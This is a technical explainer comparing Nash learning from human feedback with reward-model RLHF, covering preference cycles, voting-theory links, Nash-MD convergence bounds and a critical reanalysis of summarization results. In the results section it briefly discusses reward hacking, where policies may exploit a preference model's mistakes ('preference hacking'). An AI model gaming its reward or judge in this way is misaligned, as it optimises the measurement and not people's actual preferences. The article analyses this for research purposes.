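# Nash learning from human feedback and how it compares with reward-model RLHF on summarization

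## What is Nash learning from human feedback, and why drop the reward score?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns those choices into a score for each response and trains the model to produce responses that score highly. Instead of a score, NLHF uses a model that takes two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. It then looks for a language model that no other language model would beat on average. Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which also introduced an algorithm called Nash-MD and reported a small summarization experiment that people often cite as a win over RLHF.

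The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The original case for the method is mostly theoretical and concerns what a single score can and cannot express.

### RLHF in three steps

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers take a model trained to predict text and train it further on prompts paired with good answers. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model also serves as the reference policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

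Next come the human comparisons. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to the picks. The fit needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The symbol ≻ means "beats". The chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

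In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize its average reward minus τ · KL(π, π_ref). The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy, and the weight τ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

### The preference game

NLHF keeps the SFT model, the comparisons and the KL penalty. It replaces the reward model with a preference model P(y ≻ y′ | x), which estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then training it on human comparisons with ordinary supervised learning. They assume the model is antisymmetric, so if y beats y′ with probability 0.7, y′ beats y with probability 0.3.

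A preference between responses gives a preference between policies. Draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, and average the preference model's output over many such draws. The result, P(π ≻ π′), is a win rate. The objective is then

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

that is, the policy whose win rate against its most dangerous opponent is as high as possible.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching to another policy. Any policy wins against itself with probability 1/2, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2 against every opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem and the symmetry of the game imply that some policy, π*, does guarantee 1/2. If both players use π*, each wins with probability 1/2, and a player who deviates to some π′ wins with probability 1 − P(π* ≻ π′), which is at most 1/2. The same argument holds when the KL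 penalty is applied to both players, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium.

### Three responses in a circle

The main illustration has three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 always prefers response 1 to response 3, and type 3 always prefers response 3 to response 2. Each type chooses between the other pairs at random, with equal probability. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. If ε = 0.06, type 1 is 27.3% of people, and response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.273 + 0.727/2 = 0.637. The other preference probabilities are calculated the same way.

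| | Wins against 1 | Wins against 2 | Wins against 3 | Average | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.500 | 0.363 | 0.682 | 0.515 | 0.363 |
| Response 2 | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.485 | 0.363 |
| Response 3 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.273 |

The majority prefers response 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because they would have to satisfy r(2) > r(1) > r(3) > r(2). A Bradley-Terry model fit on uniformly sampled pairs still gives responses 1, 2 and 3 scores of roughly 0.06, −0.06 and 0. It ranks response 1 first even though response 2 wins 64% of the comparisons between them. The equilibrium mixes the three responses in the proportions shown in the last column. Each response wins exactly half the time against that mixture, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

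The people in this example have slightly odd preferences. Someone of type 1 cannot choose between responses 1 and 3, or between 3 and 2, yet always prefers 2 to 1. But a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Munos and colleagues give a second example in which one person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, calls this a Condorcet cycle.

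Maximizing reward and maximizing preference can favor different policies even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have true Bradley-Terry scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must use response 1 exactly twice as often as response 2. Mixing responses 1 and 2 in the ratio 2:1 earns an average reward of 0.73, while always giving response 3 earns 0.69. Yet response 3 beats that mixture 50 times in 99, a tiny margin, because response 2's high score raises the mixture's average reward more than its win rate. A KL penalty can impose roughly this kind of constraint, so they conclude that the two objectives differ even where Bradley-Terry holds exactly.

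### A reward depends on the company it keeps

The reward model ranked the responses by the "average" column of the table, and a short proof shows that it must. Suppose developers sample pairs from some distribution π and fit Bradley-Terry scores with unlimited data. The derivative of the fitting objective with respect to the score of response z is π(z) times the difference between z's actual win rate against π and the win rate implied by the scores. At the optimum that difference is zero, so the fitted scores imply the correct win rate against π for each response, but they may still get any particular head-to-head comparison wrong.

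The ranking therefore depends on which responses are sampled. Suppose that half of the responses the labelers see are response 1, and a quarter each are 2 and 3. The average win rates become 0.511, 0.523 and 0.455, so response 2 now ranks first, though no labeler's preferences have changed. Adding one paraphrase of response 1 to a uniform pool has the same effect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially natural in language models, whose samples tend to cluster around a few ways of answering. They also report that when the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

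An ideal preference model has no such dependence. For each pair, the best fit is the share of people who prefer y to y′, however often the pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues note that with finite data or an imperfect model, the learned preferences still depend on the sample, because estimates are better where there are more comparisons. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than for rewards, and they see a practical advantage in that developers could reuse a preference model from one training round to the next. This is plausible, but the proof covers only ideal models, not learned ones.

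### Does RLHF really pick one response?

Munos and colleagues write that the RLHF solution to their example "would deterministically select a single action". This is true only if the KL penalty is absent or very weak. With the fitted scores in the closed form above and a reference policy that weights all three responses equally, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.54, 0.16 and 0.30 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, response 1 gets over 99%. The penalty also makes the switch from response 1 to response 2 gradual as ε crosses zero, whereas Munos and colleagues criticize RLHF for switching abruptly.

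An RLHF policy can collapse onto a single response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation with three colors and cyclic preferences in which the RLHF policy ended up naming one arbitrary color every time, while a policy trained toward the equilibrium named each about a third of the time. But comparing unpenalized RLHF with a mixed equilibrium overstates the contrast. Adding the penalty makes the comparison fairer but doesn't change how RLHF ranks the responses. At τ = 0.1, the RLHF policy still gives its smallest share to response 2, even though response 2 beats the response with the largest share.

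Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, characterize the equilibrium of the penalized game in a way that makes the comparison cleaner. In the notation used here it reads

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

This is the RLHF formula with a different exponent. RLHF uses a fixed score that reflects how a response compared with the other responses in the data. NLHF replaces that score with the response's win rate against the final policy, so the standard of comparison changes with the policy.

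### The preference model can be wrong

The quality of an equilibrium depends on the preferences that define the game. Munos and colleagues point out that their equilibrium changes smoothly as ε varies near zero, but it does not change smoothly everywhere. If two of the win rates stay at 0.682 and the estimate for "2 beats 1" falls toward 0.5, the unpenalized equilibrium approaches half response 1 and half response 2. Once the estimate drops below 0.5, response 1 beats both rivals and the equilibrium contains only response 1. An error of a percentage point, well within the noise of most preference data, can decide whether response 2 appears half the time or never. A KL penalty softens this jump, as it does the one in RLHF.

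In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object that NLHF treats a learned estimate as the truth, a problem they call "fragile consensus". They instead optimize against the worst preference model within some distance of the estimate. A more basic worry is that the equilibrium argument needs antisymmetry, and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) says that several preference models now in use do not guarantee it.

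### How often do preferences cycle?

If cycles are rare, the strongest argument against reward scores matters much less in practice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Three responses allow six rankings, and when they drew the population shares of those rankings at random, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. But under their model, with at least three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

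That theorem is a weaker argument against reward models than it may seem. It assumes that each labeler ranks responses by drawing them one after another, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The probability that a labeler ranks y above y′ is then the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model describes that population perfectly. The cycles arise because a panel of fixed size votes on every pair. For any given set of responses with unequal weights, a large enough panel would make the cycles disappear. A cycle among some of the responses also doesn't always matter. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth every time.

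Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data, and Munos and colleagues cite psychological research going back to Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive choice. Neither source measures comparisons between language-model responses. The 6% figure describes randomly generated populations, so it does not estimate the rate among actual labelers.

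### What voting theory adds

Work in social choice has since matched both methods to old voting rules. Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, which is their average win rate against the sampled alternatives. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) restates this link. The unpenalized NLHF equilibrium for a single prompt is known in voting theory as a maximal lottery, a random choice among candidates that no other lottery beats on average.

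NLHF and RLHF can disagree even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and three labelers rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the equilibrium always picks it. RLHF favors response 1, which has the better average rank because every labeler prefers it to response 2. Liu and colleagues count this in favor of NLHF, but that is not obviously right, since response 1 is nobody's last choice and two of the five labelers put response 3 last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as tending to favor broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Whether a chatbot should favor broad acceptability or the majority's choice is a question about values that can't be settled with the mathematics of equilibria.

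The claim that NLHF respects diversity is also too strong. With two responses and a 51–49 split, the unpenalized equilibrium gives the majority's choice every time. It mixes responses only when none beats all the others, so a minority's choice gets a share because preferences form a cycle, not because of the minority's size. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the payoff makes the equilibrium match people's preferences exactly, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment as an alternative to both methods. Horwitz and colleagues add that an average win rate cannot distinguish a response that half the population loves and half detests from one that everybody finds acceptable. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies of a response, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can shift them, however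 close the copies are.

The best theoretical argument for NLHF concerns average utility across users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between pairs according to an individual Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility the method achieves. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, because comparisons contain too little information about how strongly people feel. At η = 10, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the highest attainable average utility.

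NLHF reaches this limit for large η, with or without a KL constraint that keeps the policy near its reference. RLHF's distortion is at least about η without the constraint and can grow exponentially in η with it. The KL term that keeps RLHF from collapsing onto one response can therefore make its worst case much worse. A typical population may be far from these worst cases. The bounds also assume unlimited comparisons and an exactly computed equilibrium, whereas developers have finite data and training algorithms that only approximate the equilibrium.

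## How does Nash-MD find the equilibrium?

Nash-MD trains a policy by repeatedly playing it against a blend of itself and the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. The theorem does not cover the version used to train language models, which differs from the idealized one in several ways.

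### Why the penalized game has one equilibrium

With the penalty included, the first player's payoff is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π′, π_ref).

The first player tries to raise this number and the second tries to lower it. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe.

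The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, if people like two responses equally and no others exist, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. With it, an equilibrium must satisfy the formula from the previous section, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). Suppose that two policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy it. Take logarithms, subtract one formula from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁). The right side becomes

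[P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂)]/τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/τ = 0.

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only for identical policies, so π₁ and π₂ are the same.

### One step of the algorithm

Each round of Nash-MD has two steps, with a step size η. The first forms a geometric mixture m of the current policy and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

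The second reweights that mixture by how well each response does against it:

π_next(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m)).

In the three-response cycle from the previous section, if the reference and starting policies are both uniform, their mixture is uniform for any τ. The win rates against it are the averages in the earlier table, which are 0.515, 0.485 and 0.500. With η = 1, the update multiplies each response's share of 1/3 by the exponential of its win rate, then rescales the shares to add to 1, so they become 0.338, 0.328 and 0.333.

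Response 2 loses share in this step even though it usually beats response 1. At this point the update ranks the responses as the reward model does, but the methods differ in later steps. As response 1 gains share, response 2 is compared with it more often, so response 2's win rate rises. At τ = 0.1 the equilibrium gives the three responses about 37%, 32% and 30%. At τ = 0.01 it gives them 37%, 36% and 27%, close to the equilibrium without a penalty.

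### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The main theorem of Munos and colleagues bounds KL(π*, π_t), the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after t rounds. The mixing step gives

KL(π*, m) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*, π_t) + ητ · [KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(m, π_ref)].

By a standard inequality for mirror descent, the family of methods that gives Nash-MD its name, the reweighting step adds at most η · [1/2 − P(π* ≻ m)] + 2η². The two bracketed terms combine into η · [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m)]. This is never positive, because the equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent in the penalized game. Dropping it leaves

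KL(π*, π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The terms combine only because the policy plays against the same mixture that appears in the KL terms. If the step size shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), induction gives the final result:

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

In their summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and trained for 10,000 steps, which gives a very loose bound of about 12.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). If the equilibrium always gave one particular response, a policy within this bound could give it as rarely as once in 270,000 tries. The theorem guarantees that the probability of every set of responses is within 0.1 of its equilibrium value only after about 6 million steps.

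The bound does improve on the starting point. The equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against the reference policy, so P(π* ≻ π_ref) − τ · KL(π*, π_ref) ≥ 1/2. Since P is at most 1, the equilibrium is at most 1/(2τ) nats from the reference policy, or 62.5 nats at τ = 0.008. With a constant step size, the bound shrinks geometrically to a floor of 2η/τ, and the best constant choice over 10,000 steps again gives about 12.5 nats. Actual convergence may be much faster than these bounds suggest, but the theorem gives no reason to think that 10,000 steps are enough, even for the idealized algorithm.

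### Why not use an older method?

Since the 1950s, game theorists have computed such equilibria with methods such as fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. The average converges to the equilibrium, but the latest strategy may not. Using this average with a language model would mean storing and sampling from many past copies of a very large network. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference policy, and its guarantee applies to the final policy, a property called last-iterate convergence.

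Online mirror descent is closer to Nash-MD. Its update for this game is the same except that it measures each response's win rate against the current policy instead of the mixture. The standard analysis again shows convergence only for the average of past policies, since the current policy may circle around the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about how serious this problem is. They write that they do not expect self-play to converge in the last iterate, even when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. But they also cite a result by Shani and colleagues that the same mirror-descent update does converge in the penalized game, at a speed that depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy. A language model gives most possible texts a minuscule probability, so the guaranteed convergence could be extremely slow. Nash-MD's bound does not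 depend on that probability, which is a theoretical advantage, though a smaller one than if self-play did not converge at all.

### From the theorem to a language model

Nobody can list every possible summary and compute its win rate, so Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. It draws a prompt x, a response y from the current policy, and a rival response y′ from the mixture. The preference model compares the two, and training moves the network's parameters in the direction

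∇log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

If the bracket is positive, the update makes y more likely. Subtracting 1/2, the value of a tie, doesn't change the average gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. It does make individual gradients less noisy, and it avoids training a second network to estimate a baseline. The last term is the KL penalty, which is weak at τ = 0.008. If y wins with probability 0.8, the penalty cancels the remaining 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.3 only once y is e^37.5 times as likely as under the reference policy.

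Generating the rival response requires a further approximation, because sampling from the geometric mixture of two distributions over whole texts is infeasible. Nash-MD-PG instead mixes the distributions one token at a time. At each position, it takes a weighted average of the two models' logits (their unnormalized log-probabilities for the next token), with weight β on the reference policy, and samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

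Mixing the models token by token produces a different distribution from the true geometric mixture of whole responses. Suppose both models start a response with A or B with equal probability, and agree on everything that follows A. After B, one model chooses the next token c with probability 0.9 and d with probability 0.1, and the other reverses these probabilities. With β = 0.5, token-level mixing starts with A half the time. The true mixture starts with A 62.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to responses on which the models disagree. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

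There are three other departures from the theorem:

- The theorem solves for the best reweighting in every round, while Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step.
- The theorem adjusts each response's probability separately. In a neural network, a change that favors one response also affects others.
- In the theorem, the reference policy's share of the mixture is ητ, which falls from 1 to about 0.0002 over 10,000 steps. In Nash-MD-PG it is a constant β that developers choose independently of τ.

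Munos and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that the policy-gradient version keeps the essence of Nash-MD. They have a good argument about one difference, the penalty. The theorem penalizes distance from the mixture and Nash-MD-PG penalizes distance from the reference policy, but the two penalties point in the same direction for a single gradient step.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also tests Nash-EMA-PG, a variant inspired by fictitious play. Its opponent uses an exponential moving average of the network's past parameters, which takes much less memory than storing old models. However, a network with averaged parameters doesn't in general behave like the average of the old policies, so this variant has no convergence guarantee.

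### Online IPO is self-play in disguise

Setting β = 0 makes the opponent the current policy, which is self-play. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, showed that another method has the same expected update. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) trains directly on pairs of responses, with no reinforcement-learning step. For a pair (y, y′), let Δ be the policy's log-probability gain on y, relative to the reference policy, minus its gain on y′. The IPO loss is (Δ − 1/(2τ))² if y wins and (−Δ − 1/(2τ))² if y′ wins. Averaged over who wins, this is

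Δ² − (2P(y ≻ y′) − 1) · Δ/τ + a constant.

IPO originally used a fixed dataset of pairs. The online version samples both responses from the current policy. To find its gradient, hold the sampling fixed and differentiate. Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both Δ and 2P − 1, so the two responses contribute equally and it is enough to follow y. Averaging over y′ then gives the update direction

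∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

up to a positive factor and constants that average to zero. This is the Nash-MD-PG gradient with β = 0. A method that its inventors did not design as a game therefore has the equilibrium as its stationary point once its data come from the current policy.

The equivalence doesn't extend to direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains on pairs without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Calandriello and colleagues show that when there are only two responses, the equilibrium is not a stationary point of online DPO unless people are evenly split between them.

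The equivalence also concerns average gradients at the same τ. Online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can reduce noise, and Calandriello and colleagues tuned τ to very different values, 1 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. By the bound above, an exact equilibrium at τ = 1 lies within half a nat of the reference policy. Such a small shift is hard to reconcile with the clear wins they report for online IPO over a reward-trained baseline. Either the code measures the penalty on a different scale or training ended far from the equilibrium in the formula.

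### What a fixed mixture weight changes

Calandriello and colleagues also introduce IPO-MD, which applies the IPO loss to pairs drawn from the mixture. Its gradients differ from those of Nash-MD-PG when β is above 0, but the two methods have the same fixed points, and these are not the equilibrium of the original game. At a fixed point the trained policy is the best response to the mixture m:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ).

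Raising this to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((1 − β) · P(y ≻ m)/τ).

This is the equilibrium condition for a game with penalty weight τ/(1 − β). The mixture is therefore an equilibrium of a more strongly penalized game, and the policy that developers train and keep is only the best response to the mixture. At τ = 0.008, the mixture's effective penalty weight is 0.0091 for β = 0.125 and 0.032 for β = 0.75.

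At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy, so training no longer leads to the equilibrium. In the three-response example with τ = 0.1, training would end with shares of 38%, 28% and 33%, with response 2 last, as it is under RLHF. A small β may still help training in practice, but a win for Nash-MD-PG with a large β would not be evidence that the equilibrium is a good goal. The derivation also assumes the true mixture, not the token-level one.

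### Later convergence results

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) later improved on Nash-MD's convergence rate by using two updates per round. The first is a trial step based on win rates against the current policy. The second starts again from the current policy but uses win rates against the trial policy. With exact win rates, the distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks geometrically to zero. With noisy estimates, some distance remains, and it grows with the noise. The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for each response.

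Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) object in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that EGPO's policy-gradient form requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical when the responses are sentences. They analyze self-play for policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network. Their proof of last-iterate convergence requires the gradient to be large whenever an opponent could exploit the policy, so that training cannot stall at a bad solution. It also requires batches that grow during training, because the best response changes as the policy changes, and a penalty above a certain strength. They do not know whether this last condition is necessary or only an artifact of the proof, though self-play with a weak penalty did not improve steadily in their small experiments.

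The remedy is to add a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. Self-play approximately solves the game with both penalties. The algorithm then updates the recent version and repeats the process. The extra penalty stabilizes each stage without changing the final target, so τ no longer has to exceed a minimum. The other conditions still apply, and any error from the network's limited flexibility carries over into the result. A practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the network's parameters as the recent version.

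In a synthetic game with cyclic preferences, Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than online IPO, EGPO and Nash-MD, while online DPO diverged. Tiapkin and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model, and had a larger Gemma model judge the responses. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56% of comparisons and online DPO in 53%. But online DPO, which doesn't aim at the equilibrium, also beat online IPO in 53%, the reverse of their order in the synthetic game. The language-model test did not measure distance from equilibrium. It also left out Nash-MD and EGPO, whose existing implementations would have taken roughly a thousand GPU-hours per configuration, and had no reward-model RLHF baseline.

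Another line of work removes the penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm that uses the last round's win rates to predict the next round's. After a burn-in period, its latest policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game geometrically. This result holds for any step size below 1 when win rates are between 0 and 1.

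The harder condition to meet is that some equilibrium must give every response a positive probability. This requires every response to win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. The three-response cycle meets this condition, but two responses with a 51–49 split do not, and neither does any realistic set of texts that includes gibberish. The bound on the burn-in period can grow as fast as the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. Chen and colleagues tested the method on games with 10 and 100 responses and did not have the resources to train a language model.

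Most of these analyses also assume that the preferences are fixed and known. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study the case where the algorithm must learn them from comparisons between responses it samples itself. If the reference policy almost never produces a good response, self-play may not discover it. They prove that for INPO, an iterative method based on mirror descent, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially in 1/τ. In their worst case at τ = 0.008, INPO can use trillions of samples without meaningful progress. They propose a separate exploring policy that looks for opponents in poorly sampled parts of the game. The exponential result is for INPO on a game built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that Nash-MD-PG fails on summarization, where the supervised model already writes reasonable summaries.

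## Did it beat the reward-model baseline on summarization?

The best versions of Nash learning beat the baseline when a language model judged the summaries. In a 2023 experiment by Munos and colleagues, the best Nash-MD-PG variant won 59.8% of comparisons against the RLHF baseline, but only two of the twelve variants won by more than sampling error. In a 2024 rerun by Calandriello and colleagues at the same laboratory, the best figure rose to 72.9%. However, two methods that do not aim for the Nash equilibrium did just as well in the rerun, and the baseline had received much less tuning than the other methods.

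### The 2023 experiment

TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts with short summaries. OpenAI researchers had collected human choices between pairs of summaries, and Munos and colleagues used 92,820 of them to train both a preference model and a reward model. Both started from T5X-XL, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters. On test comparisons where the labelers were confident, the preference model matched their choices up to 78% of the time and the reward model up to 76%. An 11-billion-parameter preference model was only slightly more accurate.

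The policies were smaller T5X-L models with 770 million parameters, all trained for 10,000 steps from the same SFT model. Munos and colleagues tried five KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.2 for the RLHF baseline, which used a plain policy gradient, and chose 0.05. For the Nash methods, they tried four from 0.005 to 0.02 and chose 0.008. The two chosen weights are not comparable, because rewards have no fixed scale and preference probabilities run from 0 to 1.

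The final comparison included eight values of the mixture weight β, from self-play (β = 0) to play against a fixed SFT opponent (β = 1). It also included four versions of Nash-EMA-PG, which used one of two averaging rates and either the latest or the averaged policy.

PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged the summaries in place of human raters. Its prompt asked it to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2. Each pair of policies got 2,000 comparisons, which gives a sampling error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The written procedure puts the policy's summary first and its rival's second, and doesn't mention swapping the order. This is a weakness because language-model judges often favor one position. But if RLHF always held the same position, the bias would have pushed all twelve comparisons the same way, so it could not explain why some variants did better than others.

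It is also unclear which texts the policies summarized in the test. Munos and colleagues mention only TL;DR, but Calandriello and colleagues evaluated on XSum, a collection of news articles, and write that the 2023 experiment followed the same procedure.

| Policy | Wins against RLHF (PaLM 2) | Wins against RLHF (training preference model) | Wins against SFT (PaLM 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, β = 0 | 48.9% | 74.1% | 98.3% |
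| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% | 98.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% | 98.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% | 98.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% | 96.5% |
| Fixed opponent, β = 1 | 14.8% | 16.7% | 94.3% |
| Nash-EMA-PG, rate 0.999, latest | 46.8% | 64.0% | 97.0% |
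| Nash-EMA-PG, rate 0.9995, latest | 32.0% | 53.1% | 96.1% |
| Nash-EMA-PG, rate 0.999, averaged | 47.7% | 61.7% | 97.7% |
| Nash-EMA-PG, rate 0.9995, averaged | 51.0% | 67.1% | 98.0% |
| RLHF | – | – | 99.0% |

Only β = 0.125 and β = 0.375 beat RLHF by more than the sampling error. Five variants clearly lost, and the other five were close to even. The win rate for β = 0.125 is almost nine standard errors above 50%, so picking the best of twelve variants cannot explain it.

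The sampling error, however, covers only the choice of summaries to compare. It excludes variation between training runs, and the table has just one trained model per setting. This variation seems substantial. The win rate is 59.8% at β = 0.125, 51.9% at β = 0.25 and 56.1% at β = 0.375. Both changes exceed the sampling error, and there is no obvious reason for a mixture weight of 0.25 to be worse than the weights on either side of it. If a second training run can change a win rate by several points, the lead at β = 0.375 is doubtful and the lead at β = 0.125 is less certain than the sampling error alone would suggest.

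### The training preference model was more generous

Under the preference model used in training, the best variant (β = 0.125) had a much larger lead over RLHF, scoring 76.9% against it. That figure includes the KL penalty, but the penalty makes little difference. RLHF scored 97.5% against the SFT model with the penalty included, and a plain win rate cannot exceed 100%, so the penalty lowered RLHF's score by at most 2.5 points. By the same reasoning, it lowered the β = 0.125 variant's score by at most 1.4 points. The variant's plain win rate against RLHF is therefore between about 74% and 78%, apart from sampling error.

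With PaLM 2 as the judge, that lead shrank by 17 points, and self-play's lead shrank by 25, from a decisive win to a tie. Noise alone does not explain the results, because a noisier judge would pull every win rate toward 50%, and PaLM 2 gave RLHF a slightly higher win rate against the SFT model than the training preference model did.

Overfitting to the preference model is a likely cause of the gap. The model disagreed with confident labelers on 22% of the test comparisons, and training against it for 10,000 steps rewards a policy for exploiting its mistakes. The RLHF policy could also exploit mistakes in its own reward model, but those may be different mistakes, so the preference model is a biased judge of the two methods. PaLM 2 is a fairer judge, but nobody checked how well it agreed with people on these summaries, and some of the gap may arise because PaLM 2 and the Reddit labelers prefer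 different summaries.

The training preference model's figures fall steadily as β increases, from 76.9% at β = 0.125 to 16.7% at β = 1, without the dip at 0.25. The runs seem to have differed less in how well they scored under the preference model than in how much of that improvement carried over to PaLM 2's ratings.

### Why did the fixed opponent do so badly?

Munos and colleagues suggest that the β = 1 variant engaged in "preference hacking", meaning that it learned to exploit the preference model's reaction to one particular opponent. (They describe its 94% win rate as a result against self-play, but in their table that figure is for the SFT model. It beat self-play only 21.1% of the time.)

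The fixed-opponent run had evidently not reached the optimum of its own objective. It was trained to beat the SFT model, but under the training preference model it did so 93.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any trained policy, compared with 98.6% for the β = 0.125 variant. If it had been hacking the preference model, its score under that model should have been high.

One possible reason is that the gradient weights each summary by its probability of winning minus 1/2. In self-play the average probability is 1/2, so good summaries get positive weights and bad ones get negative weights. If a policy already beats a fixed opponent 93% of the time, nearly all its summaries get a weight around 0.43, and the learning signal is small relative to the noise. A larger β makes the opponent weaker and should cause a milder version of the same problem. The decline at high β may therefore reflect slow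 learning, so it is poor evidence that the equilibrium is a better target than the best response to the SFT model.

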